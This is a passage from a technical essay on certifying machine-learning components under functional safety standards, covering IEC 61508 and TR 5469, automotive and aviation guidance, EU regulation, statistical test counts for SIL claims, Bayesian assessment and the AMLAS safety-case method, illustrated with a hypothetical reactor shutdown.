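In 2022, while TR 5469 was still a draft, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of Germany's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health criticised both parts of the classification. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, was published by KAN, a German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. They objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. For example, Level A1 includes both a model that prevents a minor injury and one that prevents an explosion.

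This objection is less serious if designers use the classification alongside a normal risk assessment, which would distinguish the two cases. It would be a problem if a company used the usage level instead of the SIL.

Steimers and Bömer's objection to the technology classes is harder to answer. A technology's class depends on whether existing or future standards can handle it, but TR 5469 was written because current standards don't address AI. They point out that the technology's own features don't affect its class. They suggest basing the classes instead on the properties and risks that the report discusses later, such as the complexity of deep learning.

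The published version still defines the classes by what engineers can demonstrate. Two assessors could agree on every fact about a network but put it in different classes if one accepts a new testing method and the other does not. An unchanged network could also move from class III to class II when someone publishes a better method. The class is therefore a poor description of the model itself, although defining it this way may be sensible for a scheme about available evidence.

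Ladkin raises a different objection, that TR 5469 describes AI as something that is asked for information and returns, for example, a prediction. The neural network in NASA's experimental F-15 instead adjusted the commands to the control surfaces and engines in a continuous feedback loop. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469's architectural model does not cover such systems. A model that continuously adjusts the reactor's feed would be more like the aircraft's controller than like a system that answers questions. However, TR 5469 gives prediction only as an example of an output, so the omission may be a lack of explanation rather than a deliberate exclusion.

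TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a model against it. Ladkin explains that a technical report is purely informative, but that courts and other organisations may still take it as evidence of how the profession thinks things should be done. A manufacturer who ignored the warnings in TR 5469 could have trouble defending that choice after an accident.

### The third edition and ISO/IEC TS 22440

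The technology classes will matter more if IEC keeps the draft scope of the third edition of IEC 61508. Under the draft of Part 1, the standard applies to class I software algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with the additional requirements of a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft provides only that the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. A computer could therefore meet the hardware requirements for SIL 2 while the class III model running on it had no recognised route to SIL 2.

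IEC summarises the third edition's change to Part 1 on AI as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance, so Part 1 itself does not solve the problem. The software part reached the final-draft stage on 1 June 2026, according to IEC's project record. TR 5469 notes that the old entry on AI for fault correction was under review for future editions. Until the new edition appears, the 2010 grades remain the published ones.

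ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a *technical specification*, which can contain requirements but has a lower status than a full international standard. It has three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for using AI within a safety function, for using conventional safety functions to protect an AI-controlled system, and for using AI to develop safety functions. Companies are to use it together with the functional safety standards for their industry. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, and Part 3 gives examples.

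Progress on the series has been slow. ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a new project on 6 May 2024, and Part 2 on the same day. The committee-draft vote on *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. In a 2026 press release, the German testing company TÜV SÜD still described the series as under development. The third edition's route for class II models therefore depends on a document that was not yet ready for companies to apply.

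The working group combines experts from the AI and functional safety committees, according to BSI, the British standards body. Some of the disagreement is about how much to demand of low-integrity functions. *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post from October 2025, mentions the view that risk reduction below SIL 1 should not face heavy regulation. The writer responds that AI developers sometimes put data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, so even below SIL 1 it is worth asking about requirements, configuration control and proof that the concept is valid.

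### Road vehicles and aviation

The car industry has a specification for AI, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It works alongside ISO 26262, the established standard for functional safety in vehicles. Manufacturers have to build an *assurance argument*, a structured, evidence-based case that the AI system is safe enough in its context. They also have to derive safety requirements for the model, analyse and validate the datasets, test the trained system and plan for its use on the road. The specification also covers retraining and renewed approval.

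Learned models differ from conventional software mainly in the importance of data. A programmer's instruction to brake for a pedestrian is visible in the code, but for a trained network, part of the equivalent evidence is a dataset with enough pedestrians in rain, in darkness and partly hidden behind parked cars. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) describes the result as closer to empirical validation than to deterministic proof.

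The same article is only partly right to argue that machine learning breaks ISO 26262's assumption that software behaves deterministically. A network with fixed parameters can give the same output every time it receives the same input, but engineers lack a readable specification of how it will respond to inputs they have not tested.

ISO/PAS 8800 discusses both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, but critics consider the existing automotive standards too general. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, describes a new international project under joint Chinese and American leadership, meant to set measurable targets. Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute said the failure rate for autonomous driving must be at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, and engineers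 must divide this allowance among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

One incident in 10,000 hours is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because an incident need not be a dangerous failure. Even so, the tenfold gap shows why a general failure rate for driving cannot simply replace the target for a particular safety function, such as emergency braking.

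In aviation, the standards body SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a common process for certifying aircraft products that contain AI. Egawa and Mariani listed SAE's AS6983 and EUROCAE's working group 114 among the main efforts in 2022. Conventional aviation software needs evidence that connects each requirement to the code and to tests of that code. A trained network lacks this connection because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway".

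The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a replacement called *learning assurance* in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. An applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represents them, controls the training process, and provides evidence that the model performs adequately on new data and tolerates disturbances. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The guidance is not binding, so an applicant still has to agree with EASA on how to meet the binding certification rules.

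The car and aircraft industries both ask for more evidence about data and operating conditions than IEC 61508 does. The reactor's owner could not reuse an approval granted for a car or an aircraft, because the hazards, the operating conditions and the time available to respond are different.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are normally voluntary, but EU law can make an independent assessment compulsory. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive and generally applies from 20 January 2027. It explicitly treats software as a possible *safety component*. Broadly, a safety component is sold separately to perform a safety function, and its failure would endanger people, but the machine could run without it.

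Annex I of the Regulation lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also lists machinery with such systems built in, if those systems have not been sold separately. For this machinery, the special procedure applies only to the learning system.

The manufacturer cannot approve these products alone, even if it follows every relevant standard. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that a government has designated for this work, must take part. It can examine a sample of the product type, approve and monitor the manufacturer's full quality system, or examine each unit individually.

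The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a model that continues to learn on the machine. It is unclear whether it also covers a model that finished learning in the factory, which may not evolve once installed even though machine learning produced its behaviour. The special procedure would apply to this fixed model if the term includes training before sale, but not if it refers only to behaviour after sale. A manufacturer with a fixed network has good reason to settle this with a notified body before completing the design.

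The Regulation also restricts what a learning system may do. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. On a machine, this would rule out a model that could raise a trip point beyond its safe limit. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

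None of these provisions specifies how many tests a notified body should require for a network. TÜV SÜD acknowledges that few established procedures for testing AI give assessors statistically valid, reproducible and traceable results. It has partnered with QuantPi, a testing company whose method measures a model's behaviour with stated confidence limits, without needing access to the model's parameters or training data. Such results can support a claim about performance in the conditions tested. However, both companies sell these services, and their announcement gives no failure rate that the method has demonstrated for a safety function.

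### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a wider definition of a safety component. As adopted in 2024, it includes a component that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. The second criterion can cover equipment that engineers would not regard as part of a safety function. For example, a model that controls the reactor's feed has no SIL if the shutdown is independent, but it might still be a safety component under the Act because its malfunction can start an overpressure.

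Under the Act's rules for products, an AI system that is a safety component is *high-risk* only if the product falls under one of the EU product laws that the Act lists and that law requires an independent assessment. In the 2024 text, the listed laws include those on machinery and pressure equipment. The reactor vessel would normally come under the pressure equipment rules, which also cover devices that shut equipment down before it exceeds its pressure limit. A learned model in the shutdown could therefore be high-risk even if the Machinery Regulation did not apply to it.

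High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not translate these requirements into a SIL or a maximum PFD. A model could meet its documentation requirements and still miss too many overpressures to keep the reactor safe.

The 2024 text of the Act applied the high-risk rules for products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, as part of a wider set of amendments. A manufacturer therefore needs the current consolidated text to determine both the date and how the Act applies to a particular product.

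### The position at each SIL

The table gives the position under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3. The narrow and broad readings differ on whether the entry for fault correction also covers a model that performs the safety function.

| SIL | AI that corrects faults | Learned model that decides when to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither recommended nor discouraged | No specific grade on the narrow reading, neutral on the broad one |
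| 2 | Discouraged | Undefined on the narrow reading, discouraged on the broad one |
| 3 | Discouraged | Same as SIL 2, with stricter requirements for the software |
| 4 | Discouraged | Same as SIL 2, with the strictest requirements for the software |

At every SIL, a designer may use a learned model outside the safety function under the same conditions as any other control system. Below SIL 1, IEC 61508 generally does not apply, although safety laws may.

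Although the grade for SIL 1 is neutral, the function must still meet IEC's requirements for specification, testing and assessment, and its PFD must be no higher than 0.1. An assessor could accept a simple model at SIL 1 but reject a complex one that the developer cannot explain or test well enough.

To replace the trip logic in the reactor's SIL 2 shutdown with the model, a designer would need to persuade the assessor either that AI is acceptable despite the 2010 entry or that the entry does not apply. The designer would also need evidence that the PFD, including the model's missed demands and the failures of the sensors and valves, stays at or below 0.005. Neither TR 5469 nor the two EU laws specify how many tests that would take.

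## How much failure-free testing would a SIL claim for a model need?

If the reactor's shutdown handled 598 representative overpressures without a failure, its designer could claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is 0.005 or less. The calculation is simple, but showing that it applies to a learned model is much harder.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a function fails on each demand with probability p, independently of what happened on other demands. The chance that it handles n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a PFD of 0.005, it would handle 100 in a row about 61% of the time, so 100 successes are weak evidence that the PFD is any lower. With a PFD of 0.005 or higher, it would handle 598 in a row less than 5% of the time. This is the sense in which 598 successes give "95% confidence" that the PFD is below 0.005.

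In general, a claim that the PFD is no worse than p, with confidence g, needs enough demands to make (1 − p)ⁿ no larger than 1 − g. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − g) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p at 95% confidence and 4.6 ÷ p at 99%. For functions that work continuously, the same reasoning gives −ln(1 − g) ÷ PFH failure-free hours. The table shows how much failure-free testing is needed to demonstrate the least demanding figure in each SIL band.

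| SIL | PFD to show | Demands, 95% | Demands, 99% | PFH to show | Hours, 95% | Hours, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 460,000 (53 years) |
| 2 | 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million (530 years) |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) | 46 million (5,300 years) |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) | 460 million (53,000 years) |

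A table in an annex to IEC 61508, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), specifies about 3,000 failure-free demands for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, ten times the figure above. That many demands would demonstrate a PFD of 0.001, the most demanding end of the band. The reactor needs only 0.005, for which the rule gives 598 demands at 95% confidence and 919 at 99%.

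A function that only just meets its target will probably fail the test. Even a function with a true PFD of 0.001, five times better than the reactor needs, would have only a 55% chance of getting through 598 demands without a failure.

### Testing the reactor's model

At 0.1 real demands a year, one reactor would take 5,980 years to experience 598 overpressures, and a hundred identical reactors would take about 60 years. Even the 29 demands for SIL 1 would take 290 reactor-years, so nearly all the demands must come from a simulator.

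A simulated overpressure tests the model but not the real valves and transmitters, so the model has to meet its own share of the allowed PFD. That share is 0.0016 using the less optimistic figures for the equipment. Demonstrating this takes 1,871 failure-free demands at 95% confidence or 2,876 at 99%. In a SIL 1 example, Braband and Schäbe also split the allowance, giving the hardware and the algorithm half each of the permitted 0.1.

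One test is one complete overpressure event, from normal operation until the valve closes or the pressure passes its limit. A thousand readings from one event count as one test because they are not independent. If each simulation took ten minutes, running 1,871 of them on one computer would take 13 days.

The simulated demands must also match those of real operation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, state that the probability of generating a test case must equal the probability of meeting the same case in real operation. For a control program, a test case can be a set of number sequences that show how each input changes over time. For the reactor, the simulator would have to produce jammed feed valves, cooling failures and wrong ingredients in the same proportions as in real operation, and reproduce the noise, delays and faults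 of the real transmitters.

Faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the doubt then moves to the software that runs the tests and to the *test oracle*, the rule or program that decides whether each result is correct. If the developer trained a model on the same simulator, the model may also have learned the simulator's mistakes, and the test would count them as correct.

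If the reactor simulator left out the cause of one real overpressure in 100, and the model missed every overpressure with that cause, the model's PFD in service would be about 0.01. That is six times its allowance, even if it had never failed in simulation.

A cautious designer could assume the model fails on every demand the simulator does not represent, and reserve half of the 0.0016 for those demands. The tests would then have to support a PFD of 0.0008, which takes 3,744 failure-free demands. The designer would also have to show that the simulator leaves out no more than 8 real overpressures in 10,000. To show this from operating records alone, the designer would need records of 3,744 real overpressures, all of kinds the simulator covers, which would take more than 37,000 reactor-years to collect. The claim about the simulator therefore has to rest on knowledge of the chemistry and the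 equipment.

### What one failure does to the count

If the model misses one simulated overpressure and nobody changes the model afterward, the designer can still reach 95% confidence in a PFD of 0.005, but needs 947 demands instead of 598. For 99% confidence, the number rises from 919 to 1,325. The designer has to choose the larger test in advance. Planning to stop at 598 demands if there are no failures, but to continue to 947 after a single failure, gives the model two chances to pass and lowers the confidence to about 92%.

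The developer will probably retrain the model to correct the mistake. Daniels and Tudor would then restart the count from zero, unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a correction may introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much worse this could make the program. A programmer can sometimes confine a change to one routine, but retraining can alter a network's response to any input, including those it handled correctly before.

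Repeated attempts at the test also weaken the evidence. If a developer tested 20 versions that each had a PFD of 0.005, and gave each one 598 new demands, on average one version would pass by luck. Reusing the same 598 demands would be worse, because later versions may have learned those cases. An assessor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### The conditions behind the calculation

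Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance partly because many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from operating experience and read off a SIL. They say this usually doesn't work because the mathematics requires several conditions that the developers have not established.

The first is that the inputs in future use have the same distribution as the inputs in the test. For Ladkin and Littlewood, a similar distribution is not enough. They give the example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never occurs in the operating history, but a new user's equipment occasionally sends it, and the software then stops performing its critical function. Although the old and new inputs differ only in that combination, the operating history is no longer useful for prediction.

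A learned model may have many such points, and nobody will have a list of them. On the reactor, a new catalyst, a replacement transmitter or a better feed controller could change the inputs. If the better controller prevented most of the slow overpressures, the shutdown would have to respond mainly to fast ones, and its PFD could rise even though nobody had changed the shutdown itself.

If engineers measure performance separately for each kind of demand, they can recalculate the overall failure probability when the mixture of demands changes, without starting again. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes this for learned components in vehicles, with a separate failure probability for each situation. However, this requires more tests. To show a PFD of 0.005 for each of three causes of overpressure, the reactor's designer would need 598 demands per cause. The method also does not cover situations that nobody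 has identified.

Ladkin and Littlewood's second condition is perfect failure detection. A simulator records the pressure at every moment, so missed shutdowns are easy to see if the oracle is right. In real operation, if the model misses an overpressure and the relief valve opens, or an operator happens to cut the feed, the log may show only an ordinary stop. Ladkin and Littlewood require engineers to find and count these masked failures too.

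The probability of failure must also stay constant, so the software must not change. If a company retrained the reactor's model every month and a real overpressure occurred once every ten years, almost every version would be replaced before it faced a real demand. Each version would need its own simulated test, which is possible if the test runs automatically.

Finally, earlier demands must not affect the result of the next one. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. They also imagine a program that mishandles 29 February and could run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 before it failed. Ladkin and Littlewood accept software with a memory, provided it returns to a known starting state after each demand. A small network that reads the last ten minutes of pressure data could meet this condition, but a language model that carries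 notes from one shift to the next would not, unless each test included everything it had received since its last reset.

Even careful engineers can overlook a condition that affects their software. Ladkin and Littlewood report that developers once assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

### How far testing can go

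The best-known negative results concern much higher reliability than the reactor needs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once.

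Butler and Finelli also rejected *reliability-growth models*, a popular shortcut. These models use the times between failures, as programmers find and correct faults, to predict how reliable the corrected program will be. They fitted such a model to data from an experimental program and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. They found that writing several versions of the program did not avoid the problem, because nobody could show by testing that the versions fail independently.

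Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is 50%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to see a billion failure-free hours first, or start with strong reasons to trust the program.

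They also showed that the benefit of finding faults declines as testing continues. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to failure increased less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and the remaining faults take longer to find because they rarely cause failures.

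These arguments rule out real-time tests as the only evidence for SIL 3 or SIL 4 in a continuous function, but they leave a SIL 2 claim for the reactor possible. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can run much faster in a test than in service. For a system with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They thought few real-time systems would qualify, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. A shutdown that acts once in ten years is unusually well suited to accelerated testing.

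How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the test budget and what else people know about similar systems. Engineers have cited Littlewood and Strigini as setting a fixed limit, often a PFD of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, but the two researchers denied in 2011 that they had set one.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

An assessor usually has some opinion before testing starts, and *Bayesian inference* combines the earlier evidence with the test results. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible PFD. These probabilities form the *prior distribution*, and the assessor updates them after each test. Confidence now has a more direct meaning, which is the probability that the claim is true given all the evidence.

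Nobody has enough evidence to justify a complete prior. Someone might reasonably be 75% sure that a PFD is below a certain value, but not know how to distribute that 75% among the smaller values. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with that, and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

Suppose the reactor's assessor is 75% confident before the test that the shutdown's PFD is 0.0005 or less. The worst prior puts the whole 75% at exactly 0.0005. It puts the other 25% just above 0.005, where the claim is false but the function has the best chance of passing anyway. After n failure-free demands, the confidence that the PFD is no worse than 0.005 is

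0.75 × 0.9995ⁿ ÷ (0.75 × 0.9995ⁿ + 0.25 × 0.995ⁿ)

The conservative method reaches 95% confidence after 410 demands, compared with 598 under the zero-failure rule. If the initial confidence were 90%, it would need 166 demands. At 50%, it would need 653, so weak earlier evidence can make the conservative method stricter than the zero-failure rule.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much an unjustified prior can understate the testing needed. In its example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the PFD is below one in a million and below one in 10,000, the worst prior consistent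 with both requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many.

With one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. Under some prior beliefs, no number of later successes can restore the claim after a single failure. That would happen in this example if the higher of the two thresholds were above about 0.00022 instead of 0.0001. The assessor's earlier evidence would then be too vague to rule out a PFD that is too high, so the worst case would always include one.

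### When more successes reduce confidence

Both calculations assume that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows the assessor to doubt this. In the extreme case, the results are completely correlated, so a program that passes the first test passes all the others, whatever its PFD. This could happen if every test case were too easy, or if a faulty oracle failed to notice mistakes.

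The table applies their idea to the reactor. The assessor again starts with 75% confidence in a PFD of 0.0005 or less. In the last column, the assessor also allows a 1% chance that the results are completely correlated.

| Failure-free demands | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| 598 | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 1,100 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
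| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 94.4% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 34% |

With even the slightest doubt, confidence rises at first and then falls as failure-free demands accumulate. A function with a PFD of 0.0005 would fail about five times in 10,000 demands on average, so a defective test becomes the more likely explanation for a perfect record. A less pessimistic prior would delay the fall, but Salako and Zhao prove that confidence eventually tends to zero if the assessor allows for positive correlation and gives no weight to a PFD of exactly zero.

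This result does not apply to a program that might be perfect, because perfection would also explain an endless record of success. Salako and Zhao consider perfection possible for a simple nuclear protection system, but do not expect it of software in autonomous vehicles, which relies on imperfect machine learning. It seems right not to expect it of a network that controls the reactor's shutdown either, although a very small network might be simple enough to analyse completely.

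Part of the testing budget should go to checking the oracle. After 1,100 successes, the reactor's assessor would gain more from deliberately adding faults to the model to see whether the oracle catches them than from another 1,000 ordinary runs.

### Are a model's errors random or systematic?

All of this treats a model's errors as random, like hardware failures, but whether a SIL claim may do so is disputed. The designer can give random errors a share of the PFD, but if the model's errors count as systematic, under IEC 61508 the designer should prevent them through careful development. A low error rate does not show that the designer has done this.

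Braband and Schäbe favour the random view. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, similar to fitting a line to data, so some error is normal. In their SIL 1 example, a program sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. Half of its 0.05 allowance covers misclassification, and the other half covers uncertainty from learning on a limited sample. Even this example needed fairly complex mathematics, and they do not think a number is enough by itself. The assessor must also examine the model, partly because few developers can collect the failure-free hours that a purely statistical claim requires. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) also calls all machine learning models stochastic and therefore subject to random errors.

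By contrast, *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) compares biased data and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, because they come from an imperfect design process. Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for nearly all software, except perhaps simple interlocks with no memory. They point out that the aviation software standard DO-178C does not let engineers derive a failure rate from the rigour of development. They also know of no fatal loss of a passenger jet caused by software that failed to meet its requirements under that standard or its predecessor. That record supports careful development of conventional code but is weaker evidence about learned models.

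Separating the cause of an error from its timing resolves much of the disagreement. In Ladkin and Littlewood's account, whether a program's output is correct depends only on the input, so its failures are systematic. But nobody knows when an input that causes a failure will arrive, so the failures can still have a probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the same separation for an emergency braking system. It describes the network that detects obstacles as deterministic and systematic, but treats its errors as random failures in the safety calculation, although errors can repeat across successive camera images.

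*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives a good reason to include these errors: systematic faults add to the real failure rate whether or not a standard counts them. It proposes estimating how often any remaining faults will become active, which is especially relevant to learned components because they probably contain such faults. The estimate must allow for the limited size of the test. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) recommends an upper bound on the error in new cases, not just the error rate in the test. After 598 tests without an error, the measured error rate is zero, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.005.

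Budgeting the errors is therefore reasonable, but they can become much more frequent on many reactors at once, which hardware failures from wear do not normally do. Suppose the model misses every overpressure that involves a certain impurity, and the impurity is present in one overpressure in 1,000. The model's PFD is 0.001, within its allowance. If a new supplier's material raised the proportion to one in ten, the PFD would immediately rise to 0.1 on every reactor that used the material.

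### What a SIL claim could say

A test result can support a claim about one version of a model, on one type of plant, for a stated mixture of demands. For rare demands at SIL 1 and SIL 2, the number of simulated tests is manageable. Computers could also run the 30,000 tests for SIL 4, but the share of real demands missing from the simulator would have to be well under one in 10,000. Continuous functions are harder to test, because even SIL 2 requires 3 million failure-free hours. A simulator running a thousand times faster than the plant would need about four months to test one version.

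IEC's requirements against systematic failure would still apply. The simulator would probably be the weakest part of the argument for the reactor. More test runs cannot fix that weakness, so the designer needs a different kind of evidence about the model, the process or both.

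## What can design evidence and formal proof add to test results?

Evidence about a model's design can support parts of a SIL claim that tests cannot support, such as the claim that the simulator includes every important cause of overpressure. A formal proof can show that a network never makes a particular mistake on a defined set of inputs. But neither kind of evidence is enough by itself to establish the model's PFD.

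### Which software measures still work

For conventional software, a SIL rests largely on how people specified, wrote and reviewed the program. Some of this applies to AI systems too, because much of the software around a learned model is conventional. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, separates errors in the trained model from faults in the programs that train and run it. The usual software methods are suitable for program faults such as dividing by zero or reading the wrong part of memory, but much less suitable for model errors that come from missing training data or a change in the operating environment.

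The reactor's designer still needs written requirements, such as how soon the feed valve must close. Burton notes that, except in trivial applications, nobody can specify the correct output for every input. The requirements for the model must therefore set limits on its behaviour, such as the largest share of overpressures it may miss.

Version control also still works, but it has to cover the training data, the training settings and the learned parameters (the *weights*) as well as the code. This is harder if another company supplies the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that suppliers may update language models outside the user's control, so the version an assessor approved may no longer be the one in use. A plant would need its own fixed copy of any model that triggers a shutdown.

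Engineers can also check their tools. The program that converts a trained network to run on the plant's controller could change the network's outputs, much as a faulty compiler can change how a conventional program behaves.

Code review loses most of its value for a neural network, because a reviewer can read the code that runs it but not the decision rule in its weights. Statement coverage also means little, so engineers could instead record which neurons each test activates. In a common design, each neuron is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and engineers have no general way to tell which ones matter for safety.

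### How AMLAS builds a safety case

Without a useful code review, engineers need another way to organise their evidence. One way is a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York for building one. In each stage, engineers produce certain documents and fill in a standard piece of the argument. The paper's main example is a car's camera system that must recognise stop signs.

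In the first stage, the engineers set the scope by starting from the hazard of driving through a junction without stopping and working out what the camera system must achieve, whatever technology it uses. In the example, it must detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

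In the second stage, the engineers turn the original requirements into requirements for the model. The example uses mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The model must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Because the score combines these errors, a model could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. The engineers therefore have to show that a model that meets the new requirement will also meet the original ones.

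The third stage concerns data, which partly replaces the detailed specification of a conventional program. Paterson and colleagues ask whether the data is relevant to the place of use, complete, accurate, and balanced between the classes. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the engineers must remove signs that do not exist on British roads. They also train the people who label the images and check random samples of their work. Completeness is probably the most demanding criterion. The listed levels of weather, light, damage and obstruction give 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every combination that can occur. The engineers find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones.

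In the fourth stage, training, the developers log each decision and the reason for it. They usually produce many candidate models and choose one using internal test data. In the fifth stage, verification, the chosen model is tested on data not used to develop it, including especially difficult cases such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Finally, the engineers install the model and repeat the tests on the actual hardware. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, which could make detection worse. This stage continues after installation. Clinical use of an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis revealed a hazard that the design stages had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the engineers had to revise their hazard analysis.

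### One claim about the reactor

Suppose the reactor's feed must stop before the pressure reaches 10 bar, and a small network decides when to close the valve. The safety case could include the claim that the network sends the shutdown signal in time when cooling fails. The table traces this claim to its evidence.

| Stage | What the designer must support | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Stopping the feed before 10 bar prevents a burst after a cooling failure | Hazard analysis, reaction calculations, measured valve closing time |
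| Model requirements | The model misses no more than 1.6 such events in 1,000, even with normal transmitter errors | Calculation of the model's share of the PFD, review by process engineers |
| Data | The simulated events include full and partial cooling failures for every recipe and feed rate in use | List of events by cause and condition, comparison of the simulator with plant records |
| Training | The selected network is suitable, and its origin is traceable | Development log, internal test results, identifier of the weights |
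| Verification | The network meets the requirement on new events | 1,871 failure-free simulated events, a proof for a stated range of readings |
| Deployment | The plant's controller gives the same answers fast enough | Repeated tests and timing measurements on the controller |

Reviewing the data can reveal problems that more simulated tests would not. For example, a process engineer who compares the simulator's list of causes with the hazard analysis may notice that the simulator's list leaves out a partial blockage of the cooling jacket.

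However, the designer cannot use the same data for every purpose. Paterson and colleagues want development data to be balanced and verification data to over-represent difficult cases. The statistical test for a PFD needs overpressures in the proportions that occur on the plant. Suppose half of the verification events are fast overpressures, but only 10% of real ones are. A model that misses 1% of the fast ones and none of the slow ones would fail on 0.5% of the verification events but only 0.1% of real demands. The designer must either run a separate statistical test or adjust the verification results for the different proportions.

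AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before installation, not for language models. Lee and colleagues explain that language models are harder to cover because developers discover many of their abilities only after training, and there may be no agreed correct answer to test against. An engineer can label whether a simulated overpressure needed a shutdown, but would find it harder to label free-form advice to an operator as right or wrong.

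### How a verifier proves a property

*Formal verification* uses mathematics to check every input in a region at once, whereas a test checks one input at a time. The engineer states a property, which consists of an input region and a set of allowed outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region gives an allowed output, or to find a *counterexample*, an input that gives a forbidden one. If the verifier runs out of time before doing either, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

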